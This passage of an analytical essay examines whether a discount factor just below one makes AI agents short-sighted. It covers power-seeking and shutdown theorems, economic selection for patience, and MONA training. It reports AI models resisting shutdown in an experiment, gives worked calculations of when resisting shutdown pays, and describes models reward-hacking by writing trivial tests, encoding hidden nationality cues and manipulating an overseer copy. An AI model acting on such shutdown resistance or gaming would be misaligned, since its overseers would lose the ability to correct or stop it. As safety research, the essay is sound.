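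Such an agent need not reverse its preferences, because it learns from having survived and grows more patient. In the earlier choice between 10 units and 15 one step later, an agent whose k stayed at 1 abandoned its plan to wait for the 15. This agent also starts with k = 1, but surviving ten steps is evidence that the hazard is low, so its k falls to 1/11. The 15 units one step away are now worth 13.75, so it keeps to its plan. Its discount function changes with its age, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends Strotz's result to functions of this kind. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes more confident of its survival over time.

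### A small chance of an endless future

Under the hyperbolic weights, an agent that doesn't discount has an infinite expected total reward, even though it is certain to end at some point, because it can't rule out hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. With a reward of 1 per step and k = 0.01, its expected total is about 920 over the first million steps and about 2,300 over the first trillion, and it keeps growing without limit.

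Infinite totals also arise if the agent gives any positive probability to never ending, even if it isn't immortal from the start. Suppose its hazard rate begins at 1% per step and it halves the rate every 100 steps. It then has about a 13% chance of lasting forever, so its expected total is infinite. A plan that gives it only a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting forever also has an infinite expected total, so plain addition can't rank the two plans. A finite future therefore seems to free the agent from the theorems only if the agent is certain that there will be an end.

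The agent can still prefer the 13% chance if it compares running expected totals, as the overtaking criterion does. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) gives axioms, including monotonicity and Koopmans's stationarity, for ranking endless reward streams without discounting. But for an agent that compares plans this way, a chance of living forever outweighs everything else. It would give up a guaranteed life of a billion steps for a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever, because the gamble's expected running total is higher after 10²¹ steps. Khan and Stinchcombe prove an even more extreme result for a class of completely patient preferences. If utility stays constant until extinction, the value of a policy is that utility multiplied by the chance that extinction never comes. All policies under which extinction is certain are then equally bad, however long it takes.

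If the universe is heading for heat death, a state with no usable energy left, then no agent can act forever and every total is finite. This is a good reason to think an endless future unlikely, but an agent that allows even a one-in-a-million chance that the physics is wrong still has an infinite expected total. And even an agent certain of heat death could be perfectly patient about any plan of practical interest, because the deadline is so remote.

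Bounded utility deals with the problem more securely. The cap must apply to the agent's whole life, because rewards capped at 1 per step can still add up to infinity. An agent could, for example, value a total reward of R at 1 − e^(−R/1000). A total of 1,000 is then worth about 0.63 and an endless future is worth 1, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever is worth only a trillionth. The agent still doesn't discount, because R doesn't depend on when the rewards arrive. It is a case of the multiplying agent that Peitler's conditions allow, since e^(−R/1000) is a product with one factor for each step. It also still values survival, since cutting the hazard rate from 1% to 0.1% raises its expected utility from about 0.09 to 0.5. Its weakness is that it values an endless stream of 1 per step the same whether or not a million steps of nothing come first.

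Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. An agent that treats any chance below one in 100 million as zero can dismiss an endless future if it gives that future a probability below the threshold. But it must apply the rule to whole plans. If it judges each step separately, it will also ignore a hazard of one in a billion per step, which has a 63% chance of ending its life within a billion steps. The rule also conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, because an agent that prefers A to B would be indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of A and the same chance of B. Independence is one of the axioms supported by a full money-pump argument, so anyone who expects capable agents to become coherent has reason to doubt that they would follow this rule.

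Finally, the agent could discount future rewards. If its rewards per step are bounded, any discount factor γ below 1 makes its expected discounted total finite, whatever probability it gives to an endless future. With γ = 1 − 10⁻¹², for example, an endless stream of 1s is worth a trillion, and a reward a million steps away loses about a millionth of its value.

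## Does a discount factor just below one make an agent short-sighted?

The impatience axioms allow any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, but the argument for myopia holds only if γ is low enough that gathering resources or resisting shutdown isn't worthwhile for the agent. How low that is depends on how long each time step lasts, how fast resources can grow and what the agent would lose by complying.

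### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is one measure of how far ahead an agent looks. Another is the half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. It equals ln 0.5 / ln γ steps, which for γ near 1 is about 69% of the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Horizon with one-second steps | Horizon with one-day steps |
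|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 10 seconds | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 100 seconds | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years |
| 0.999999 | 1 million | 693,000 | 12 days | 2,700 years |
| 1 − 3.15 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 100 years | 8.7 million years |

The last row shows a discount rate of 1% a year converted to one-second steps. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 1−γ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. An agent with one-second steps and γ = 0.999 also has a discount factor just below 1, but it is myopic by any practical standard, because it gives a reward a day away a weight of about 10⁻³⁸.

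An agent acts once per step, so its steps get shorter when it runs faster. An agent that acts once per second with a discount factor γ of 0.99 has a horizon of 100 seconds. If developers speed it up a hundredfold and leave γ unchanged, its horizon shrinks to one second. To keep the old horizon, they would have to raise γ to about 0.9999.

The agent still values rewards beyond its effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 1/23,000 of its value, so the agent will work for it if it is large enough. Few single rewards are that large, but resources that compound can grow to that size.

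### When growth outweighs discounting

Suppose an agent's resources grow by a fraction g at each step if it reinvests them, and its reward is proportional to what it spends. As with the growing payment in the stopping problem, waiting increases the agent's discounted reward whenever γ(1+g) is above 1, that is, whenever resources double in less time than the half-life.

Growth can make an agent with a very short horizon behave patiently. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and growth g of 12% a step, γ(1+g) is 1.008. One unit grows to about 83,500 units after 100 steps, which are worth 2.2 units now. The agent has an effective horizon of ten steps, yet it does better by reinvesting everything for 100 steps than by spending anything today.

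Diminishing returns weaken this result but don't remove it. If the agent's reward is the logarithm of what it spends, its best plan is to spend a fraction 1−γ of its holdings at each step, here a tenth, and reinvest the rest, which still makes its holdings grow by 0.8% a step.

The condition can be demanding in calendar time. With one-second steps and γ = 0.99, resources would have to double in about 69 seconds, and very few investments do that. With γ = 0.999999, they would have to double in eight days. A factory can't grow that fast, though software that can copy itself onto other people's computers perhaps could. At a discount rate of 1% a year, any investment that doubles within 70 years is worth making. So an agent that looks myopic in a slow-growing environment may look acquisitive in a fast-growing one.

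### When resisting shutdown pays

Imagine that an agent's operators decide to switch it off. If it complies, it earns 1 per step for m more steps and then nothing. If it resists, it earns nothing for k steps, because resisting takes up all its effort, and then 1 per step forever. The two options are worth

- complying: (1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ)
- resisting: γᵏ/(1 − γ)

Resisting is better when γᵏ + γᵐ is greater than 1. If k and m are both 100, γ¹⁰⁰ must be above one half, which means γ must be above about 0.993. With γ = 0.99, complying is worth 63 and resisting 37, so the agent lets itself be switched off. With γ = 0.995, complying is worth 79 and resisting 121, so it resists.

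The threshold depends heavily on how much notice the agent gets. In this table resisting always costs 100 steps.

| Steps of reward left if the agent complies (m) | γ above which resisting is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 0.982 |
| 100 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

The first row is a problem for the hope that impatience will keep AI systems under control. An agent that faces immediate shutdown gets no reward for complying, so resisting is better for any positive γ, however small. Impatience makes an agent comply only when complying gives it some reward in the meantime, or when resisting has a downside other than delay.

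Good security also raises the threshold. If resistance succeeds with probability p and otherwise earns nothing, resisting is better when pγᵏ + γᵐ > 1. If k and m are both 100 and p is 0.1, γ must be above about 0.999. But for any positive p, some γ below 1 is still high enough, because success brings an endless stream of reward.

The points above concern agents that value later rewards less simply because they come later. An agent whose horizon is short only because it may not survive has an extra reason to remove threats to its survival.

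### What the power-seeking theorems prove at each discount factor

The shutdown calculation assumes that the agent can serve its goal better by running for longer. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how common such goals are, using Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In the paper's version, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward.

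They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. For each possible reward function R, take V*(s, γ), the discounted value of the best policy that starts in state s. Then subtract the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, average over reward functions and rescale:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The rescaling keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose one of two other states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

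The theorems describe what holds for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by reassigning a function's rewards to different states. An action tends to be optimal compared with an alternative if, for every reward function, it is optimal under at least as many of these reassignments as the alternative is.

Two of the main results hold for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. First, if one state offers a copy of every option that another state offers, and perhaps more, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. Second, if one action leads to options that include a copy of those that another action leads to, and the two sets of states are suitably separate, the first action tends to be optimal.

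Discounting can make an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown much weaker. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter a building with nine rooms. From the first room it can go straight to any of the other eight, and it can stay in any room. Shutdown has its own reward, since being off might serve some goals best, and all ten rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that entering the building is best is 0.5 + 0.4γ, where γ is the discount factor. That is 50% at γ = 0, 86% at γ = 0.9 and 89.6% at γ = 0.99.

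In this example, the options are only one step away. If the other eight rooms were 100 steps away, and each step of the journey gave the same reward as a step in the first room, the chance would be 0.5 + 0.4γ¹⁰⁰. That is barely above 50% at γ = 0.9, 65% at γ = 0.99 and 86% at γ = 0.999. So a low γ makes distant options less appealing, even though the theorem holds in all three cases.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetries these two results require. Their more widely applicable results, including the general one about shutdown, concern agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case of γ = 1. Such agents tend towards states from which they can reach more long-run patterns of behaviour. A shutdown state offers only one pattern, staying off, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal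 to avoid being eaten by a ghost straight away, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. But they leave it to future work to connect what tends to be optimal at γ = 1 with what tends to be optimal just below it. In a finite environment, every reward function has a threshold below 1 above which the best discounted policies also maximise average reward. Making the connection is difficult partly because no single threshold works for all reward functions.

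An action that leads to more power also isn't always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, two positions have powers of 3/4 and 2/3, but heading for the more powerful one is a detour and is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* conjectures that when the discount factor γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Its theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and it cautions that they don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

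Impatient agents may also seek power. Turner (2022) suggests in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that greedy policies might gather short-term power, while policies optimal for γ near 1 might gather long-term power. When γ is 0 and each action has only one possible result, the most powerful state is the one with the most possible next states.

Having more immediate options can mean having fewer later ones. For example, suppose position A offers a choice of three states for one step and then a single dead end, while position B offers one next state and then a choice of ten places to stay. With random rewards as before, A has more power than B when γ is below about 0.38, and less when γ is higher. A short-sighted agent would tend to keep its immediate options open and neglect its later ones.

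Neither work models how an agent gets its goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that a trained agent has a goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that all such goals are equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training.

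Their proof starts with a goal that favours shutdown and swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for some state that the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so the new goal favours carrying on if the expected discounted number of visits to the other state is above 1. If the agent first reaches that state k steps later than it would have shut down, and returns every m steps, this condition is γᵏ + γᵐ > 1, the same inequality as in the shutdown calculation.

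If n states pass the test, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Suppose nine states have k and m equal to 10 and another 90 have k and m equal to 100. At γ = 0.95 only the nine pass, so the share is at least 90%. At γ = 0.995 all 99 pass, so it is at least 99%. At γ = 0.9 none pass, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown.

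### The price of an impatient agent

If low γ makes an agent easier to switch off, developers might build impatient agents. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains the drawback of doing so. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

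By the First Theorem, an agent that satisfies six conditions will try to stop the button being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it has the opposite preference. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button. The Second Theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have a preference one way or the other. Suppose an agent cares about discovering facts and can discover between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one. Matching each possible short life with each possible long one gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most six of them.

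The Third Theorem brings in patience. Thornley illustrates it with an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 facts at step 1, whatever happens afterwards. The agent also doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or after a further step in which it discovers nothing. It follows that:

1. It prefers "nothing, then 101 facts, then shutdown" to "50 facts, then nothing, then shutdown".
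2. It is indifferent between "50 facts, then nothing, then shutdown" and "50 facts, then shutdown".
3. So it prefers "nothing, then 101 facts, then shutdown" to "50 facts, then shutdown".

The agent will therefore give up 50 facts at step 1 to stay on for step 2. The general theorem holds without assuming indifference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of which other options are available, and that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. If such an agent is willing to trade some success now for more later, then in some cases it will give up some success to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

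An exponential discounter needs little patience to prefer the 101 facts, because γ only has to be above 50/101, or about 0.495. An agent with γ = 0.5 has an effective horizon of two steps and still prefers them, so even a very myopic agent will give up something to keep running.

An agent with discount factor γ that earns a steady reward per step will give up at most γ/(1−γ) times that reward now to avoid a permanent shutdown at the next step. This limit rises with γ, from one step's reward at γ = 0.5 to 9 steps' at 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999,999 at 0.999999. Thornley describes the result as a trade-off, because patience makes an agent more useful but also more willing to give up reward to interfere with its shutdown button. An agent with no patience at all would seem to us to be flailing about, since it would ignore everything beyond its next action.

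Thornley nevertheless considers impatient agents a promising idea. Developers could train them by giving higher rewards for early results than for late ones. The question is then whether people can always ensure that interfering would require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

An agent with a discount factor γ just below one can sometimes be patient enough to do useful work but too short-sighted to resist shutdown. Suppose a useful project takes 1,000 steps and yields twice the reward the agent could get immediately by abandoning it. The agent will take on the project if γ is above about 0.9993. Suppose also that resisting shutdown would mean 10,000 steps without reward, while complying would leave the agent 10,000 steps of reward. The agent will then resist only if γ is above about 0.99993, so an agent with γ = 0.9995 finishes the project and complies with the shutdown.

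But if the operators give the same agent only ten steps' notice, complying is worth about 10 and resisting about 13.5, so it resists. Impatience therefore does more to make an agent accept a planned retirement than an emergency shutdown, even though people need the off switch most in emergencies.

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness instead of patience. In a forum post also titled *The shutdown problem*, Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths, while still preferring to do well within each length. Such an agent could be as patient as its work requires. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this approach has a drawback too. In one test environment, agents trained this way choose at random between a two-step life and a five-step life, even though they could collect more coins in the longer one. They would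 still choose at random if the longer life offered a hundred times as many coins.

### Do the theorems show that AI would seize power?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support fears of catastrophe at all. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that those fears require the strong claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds three gaps between this claim and the results of Turner and colleagues.

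One is "premise shifting". The theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and an agent might do both to save whales. Having more power, in the technical sense, means being better able to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from there to seizing resources from humans.

This objection is sound about catastrophe. It matters less for the narrower question of whether discounting makes an agent easy to switch off, because the theorems are about shutdown. The growth condition also supplies some of the missing argument about resources, since an agent benefits from accumulating them whenever they double within its half-life, but it doesn't show that the agent would take them from people.

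Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers an earlier version of Thorstad's argument with a more general model. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and maximises the expected value of a randomly drawn utility function over the final outcomes. Tarsney shows that power, under several definitions, is useful for most such utility functions. But no goal that is useful for most of them can rank all of an agent's options, so the result often can't be used to predict what the agent will do. It is more predictive if the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The model has no discounting, so an outcome counts the same however long the branch that leads to it. The result therefore strengthens the case that patient agents seek power, but doesn't show what impatient ones would do.

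In the "threat durability" objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states, the rest of the world has nine rooms, and each gets a random reward, the highest reward is in Dreamland about 92% of the time. By the reasoning that made agents avoid shutdown, most patient agents should now enter Dreamland and stay there. Either they would, and the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict behaviour.

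The best reply is to accept the second option and restrict the goals. An agent that wants something in the outside world, such as cured patients or manufactured goods, has no reason to value one number of sheep above another, but it does have reason to care about differences among the states in which it is still working. Counting is then fair only outside Dreamland. But this reply assumes something about what AI systems will want, and the theorems seemed to need no such assumption. The shutdown calculation is also not undermined by Dreamland, because it counts no states, but it assumes from the start that the agent earns more by running.

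The last gap is "motivational inertness". An agent acts on the rewards it has, even if most reassignments of those rewards would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem offers a partial answer, because it considers only goals that fit an agent's training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects their assumption that all such goals are equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it never saw one in training. This seems right for systems that learn general concepts, and it makes n/(n+1) a poor forecast. The theorem is still a reason for concern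 about situations so unlike training that the lessons don't carry over.

None of these objections depends on the discount rate. If Thorstad is right, what advanced AI will value makes it less dangerous than the theorems suggest, however patient it is.

### When people ask the agent to stop

Thorstad's reply to Thornley starts with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but being told to drop it changes that preference, and the dog drops it. Thorstad argues that Thornley's First Theorem applies only to an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down.

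A request to stop could change the agent's choice in two ways. First, an agent that cares about human wishes may object to tampering with the button after a request, even if it didn't object before, which would violate one of the First Theorem's conditions. Second, the request is evidence that carrying on will end badly, since people usually have a reason for wanting to stop a machine. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system treats human behaviour as information about what it should do, relies on the same idea. Thorstad notes that the philosopher Sven Neth has challenged that approach.

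Experiments on language models give the distinction some support. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and reached later problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance didn't require a long horizon, because the next problem was only a few steps away.

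The reply is weaker against the Third Theorem, which doesn't assume that the agent is indifferent to tampering. An agent that dislikes disobeying requests has a reason not to resist, but a patient agent may resist anyway. If an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and faces permanent shutdown at the next step, deterring it would require a dislike of disobedience as strong as its dislike of losing 99 steps of reward at γ = 0.99, or almost a million at γ = 0.999999. Thornley adds that nobody yet knows how to confirm that a trained aversion is strong enough, or general enough to cover methods of interference that the training didn't include. Impatience would help because a weaker aversion would be enough.

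Discounting would also make the agent less responsive to warnings of distant harm. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 earns a reward of 1 per step, so carrying on is worth about 100. After receiving a request to stop, it believes there is a 1% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster it rates at −20,000. If the disaster would be immediate, the expected loss is 200 and the agent shuts down. If it would come 500 steps later, the discounted expected loss is only about 1.3 and the agent carries on.

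## Do training, competition or self-modification favour patience?

The impatience axioms don't determine the discount factor γ, so if advanced agents turn out to have similar horizons, something else will be the cause. The way developers train a system could make it patient or impatient. Competition could leave most resources with patient agents. An agent that can rewrite its own preferences might change how much it cares about the future.

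### Why patient households end up with the capital

Frank Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that a society whose members discount at different rates would split into a thrifty class that enjoys bliss and an improvident class that lives at subsistence level. Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

In Becker's model, a fixed number of households live forever, and each has its own constant γ. Households earn wages and can save by lending capital to competing firms, but they can't borrow against future wages. There is no risk, and households can consume or invest the economy's single good.

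A household keeps its wealth steady if γ(1+r) = 1, where r is the return on capital. Suppose the most patient households have a γ of 0.98 and the others 0.96. If r is above 2.04%, the patient households keep saving, and the extra capital pushes the return down. At 2.04% they stop adding to their wealth. But γ(1+r) is only about 0.98 for the less patient households, so they run down their savings until they have only their wages. In the steady state, the most patient households own all the capital. Later work showed that the economy doesn't always settle into this state, so the less patient households may keep some capital on some paths.

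This pressure, unlike the one in coherence arguments, does not require anyone to make a mistake. The impatient households consume early because they prefer to, and they are no worse off by their own standards.

The result depends only on which households are most patient relative to the others, so households with a γ of 0.6 would own everything if that were the highest γ in the economy. The pressure towards patience also weakens as γ rises. Suppose two agents each spend a fraction 1−γ of their wealth at every step and invest the rest at the same return. If their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.95, the second agent has only 1.6% as much wealth as the first after 100 steps. But an agent's relative wealth takes at least one of its own discounting half-lives to halve, however patient its rival is, and that half-life is very long when γ is close to 1. Competition of this kind therefore removes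 very myopic agents quickly but changes the relative wealth of patient ones only slowly.

### What markets select besides patience

Beliefs matter too. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who face risk and may disagree about the odds. If markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on or insure against every possible event, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in the long run. In a survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), they give each trader a survival index:

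index = log γ − (error in the trader's beliefs)

The error is the Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses almost everything.

For example, suppose traders bet on a fair coin, and one of them has a γ of 0.99 but thinks heads has a 60% chance. This trader's error is about 0.02, so they do as well as an accurate trader with a γ of 0.97. They drive out an accurate trader with a γ of 0.95 but lose to one with a γ of 0.98. A highly capable AI system could therefore compete with more patient rivals as long as it forecasts better than they do.

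The theorem also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley explain that in a growing economy, the curvature of a trader's utility matters as well. Suppose the economy grows by 3% a step. One trader has a γ of 0.99 and gets utility −1/c from consuming c, and the other has a γ of 0.95 and gets utility √c. The first trader is more patient but strongly dislikes being poorer now than later, so it spends early in expectation of future wealth. Once the second trader holds nearly everything, savings return about 6.8% a step. At that return, the first trader's spending grows by only 2.8% a step, which is slower than the economy, so its share shrinks toward zero.

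The result can fail if markets are incomplete. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset may bid up its price so far that accurate traders sensibly save less, consume more and are eventually driven out of the market. Blume and Easley also report an example in which a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out.

Competition selects agents by what they do with their wealth, whatever their reasons, so an impatient agent can win if it has another reason to save. In *A note on Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology*, Tsukahara (2016) considers households that value both consumption and wealth for its own sake. If capital is not very productive, the most impatient household could end up owning all of it. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that firms that maximise their expected discounted dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow certain other rules have a chance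 of surviving indefinitely. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms may be ones that did not maximise profits.

### What would stop the patient from winning

Patient agents accumulate the most wealth only if they keep what they save. A flat tax on returns doesn't change who accumulates the most, because the most patient household still has the strongest reason to save. A progressive tax can stop wealth from concentrating. If the return on capital is 4.17%, a household with a γ of 0.96 keeps its wealth steady. If the government takes 51% of the richest households' returns, they receive 2.04%, and a household with a γ of 0.98 also stops accumulating. Theft aimed at large fortunes has much the same effect. A household with a γ of 0.98 that loses 2% of its savings to theft at each step needs a return of 4.1% to keep saving, about the same as a household with a γ of 0.96 that loses nothing.

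Death also interrupts accumulation. In a model by Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), some people die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose discount factors are random. Patient people are richer on average, but they don't end up with all the wealth. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin find that less patient agents may also hold capital in the long run if new agents keep entering the economy with nothing.

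Developers who regularly reset or replace their AI agents would interrupt accumulation in the same way. An agent with a γ of 0.99 builds up 62 times the wealth of a rival that starts equally rich but has a γ of 0.95 over 100 steps, but only 1.5 times as much over ten. If its owner replaces it every ten steps and gives its budget to a successor with an unrelated γ, the advantage doesn't compound beyond those ten steps.

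Most AI agents work with money and computers that belong to someone else. The models above then predict that patient owners will become rich, but a patient owner doesn't need a patient agent. Pitis's equivalence shows that an owner who can forecast the long-run value of each action can get far-sighted behaviour from an agent with a γ of zero. Competition can also favour short-sighted agents if owners copy the agents that perform best over a short period. An owner who compares agents by quarterly profit will copy those whose plans pay off within the quarter, even if another agent would have earned more over ten years.

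### Hanson's race to the top

The economist Robin Hanson extends the case for patience beyond markets in *Long Views Are Coming*. Organisms, genes, cultures, firms and nations all compete to influence the distant future. If the competition lasts long enough, units that care about the distant future and can plan for it should emerge and come to dominate. Hanson calls this a "race to the top" because each unit benefits from learning to take a long view without needing to coordinate with the others.

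The record so far gives this argument only weak support. Predators plan for part of a chase, and it took a lot of cultural selection before farmers planned a year ahead. Modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years but do badly at anything much longer. Hanson attributes this to long-range planning being difficult and planners having poor incentives. A failed five-year plan can wreck the planner's career, but someone who writes a bad fifty-year plan can have a long and comfortable career before anyone finds out. He suggests holding planners to account with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

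If poor planning has held back those who take a long view, AI systems that plan well could remove that obstacle. But Hanson's argument includes no timeline, and it is more relevant to which agents will dominate after a long period of competition than to the first very capable systems.

Hanson would welcome the change because he thinks the world neglects its future and tolerates avoidable risks of extinction. If ordinary people can't learn to take a long view, he suggests releasing some organisations from tight human control and letting selection make them more far-sighted. He admits to reservations about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from people's. Anyone who hopes AI will be myopic would want to avoid this outcome, since such entities would have both the patience to pursue long-range plans and the freedom to carry them out.

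### How training shapes an agent's horizon

Developers choose what their systems are rewarded for long before market selection can act. A discount factor (γ) below 1 weakens the link between an early action and a late reward. With γ at 0.99, training does little to encourage a good start to a 1,000-step task. Yang and colleagues reported that developers of language models often set γ to 1. The main limit is then the length of the episode, because training does not reward an action for benefits that arrive after the episode ends.

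Customers want systems that can do long tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes people moving from short exchanges with chatbots to delegating work to agents for minutes or hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks in its own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

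These figures measure ability, not patience. An agent can complete a four-hour task because it cares about the final result, because each step brings its own reward, or because it has learned a routine that happens to lead there. A perfectly patient agent may fail because it loses track of its plan. The hours also measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent works or how many steps it takes. We therefore can't infer an agent's γ from its success on long tasks, although that success does rule out short-sightedness caused by an inability to plan.

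A system may learn goals that extend beyond its training episodes. Suppose developers train an agent to run a warehouse in one-day episodes. It might learn to want the warehouse to run well only that day, or on later days too. As long as nothing in training forces a choice between today's results and tomorrow's, both goals lead to the same behaviour and reward. If developers add such choices, an agent that invests in tomorrow will score lower, and training will discourage the long-range goal. But an agent that understood this could put today first during training to keep its long-range goal.

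Conversely, long episodes don't guarantee far-sighted goals. Hanson observes that machine learning systems selected for their results at the end of a game mostly achieve those results by reacting to their immediate situation.

### Short-sighted training by design

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes making training short-sighted on purpose. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

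Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces it only for

(immediate reward) + (overseer's approval)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards have no effect, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. The formula resembles the one in Pitis's equivalence, except that the value of the future comes from the overseer's forecast instead of the agent's own best policy. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that would increase its reward at a later step, unless the overseer thinks the preparation is a good idea.

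Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

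In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. The applicant's finances predicted the right answer 70% of the time, but the researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted it every time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass nationality on through the tone of the rewritten text. Given two teachers who differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's doubtfully, without mentioning nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. The same change had no effect on the model trained with MONA, which performed about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

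The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera with one box so they could push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended.

These results show that a short optimisation horizon can remove a long-range incentive, but not that it produces an agent with short-range goals. Farquhar and colleagues point out that myopic training can still produce policies that work over longer periods, just as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph. If developers have also given a model a lasting character, it may pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. The two experiments with language models had only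 two steps per episode, so they provide little evidence about how the method would work on tasks that take hours.

Approval also has to depend on whether the overseer finds a plan sensible, not on how well it turns out. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when an older, frozen copy of the model finished the task. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy, and the reward hacking returned. Relying on the overseer's judgment limits the agent to plans the overseer can appreciate. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and MONA would probably not have produced it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, which they think developers can monitor in other ways. Whether future systems get short-sighted training will therefore depend on whether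 developers are willing to accept lower performance.

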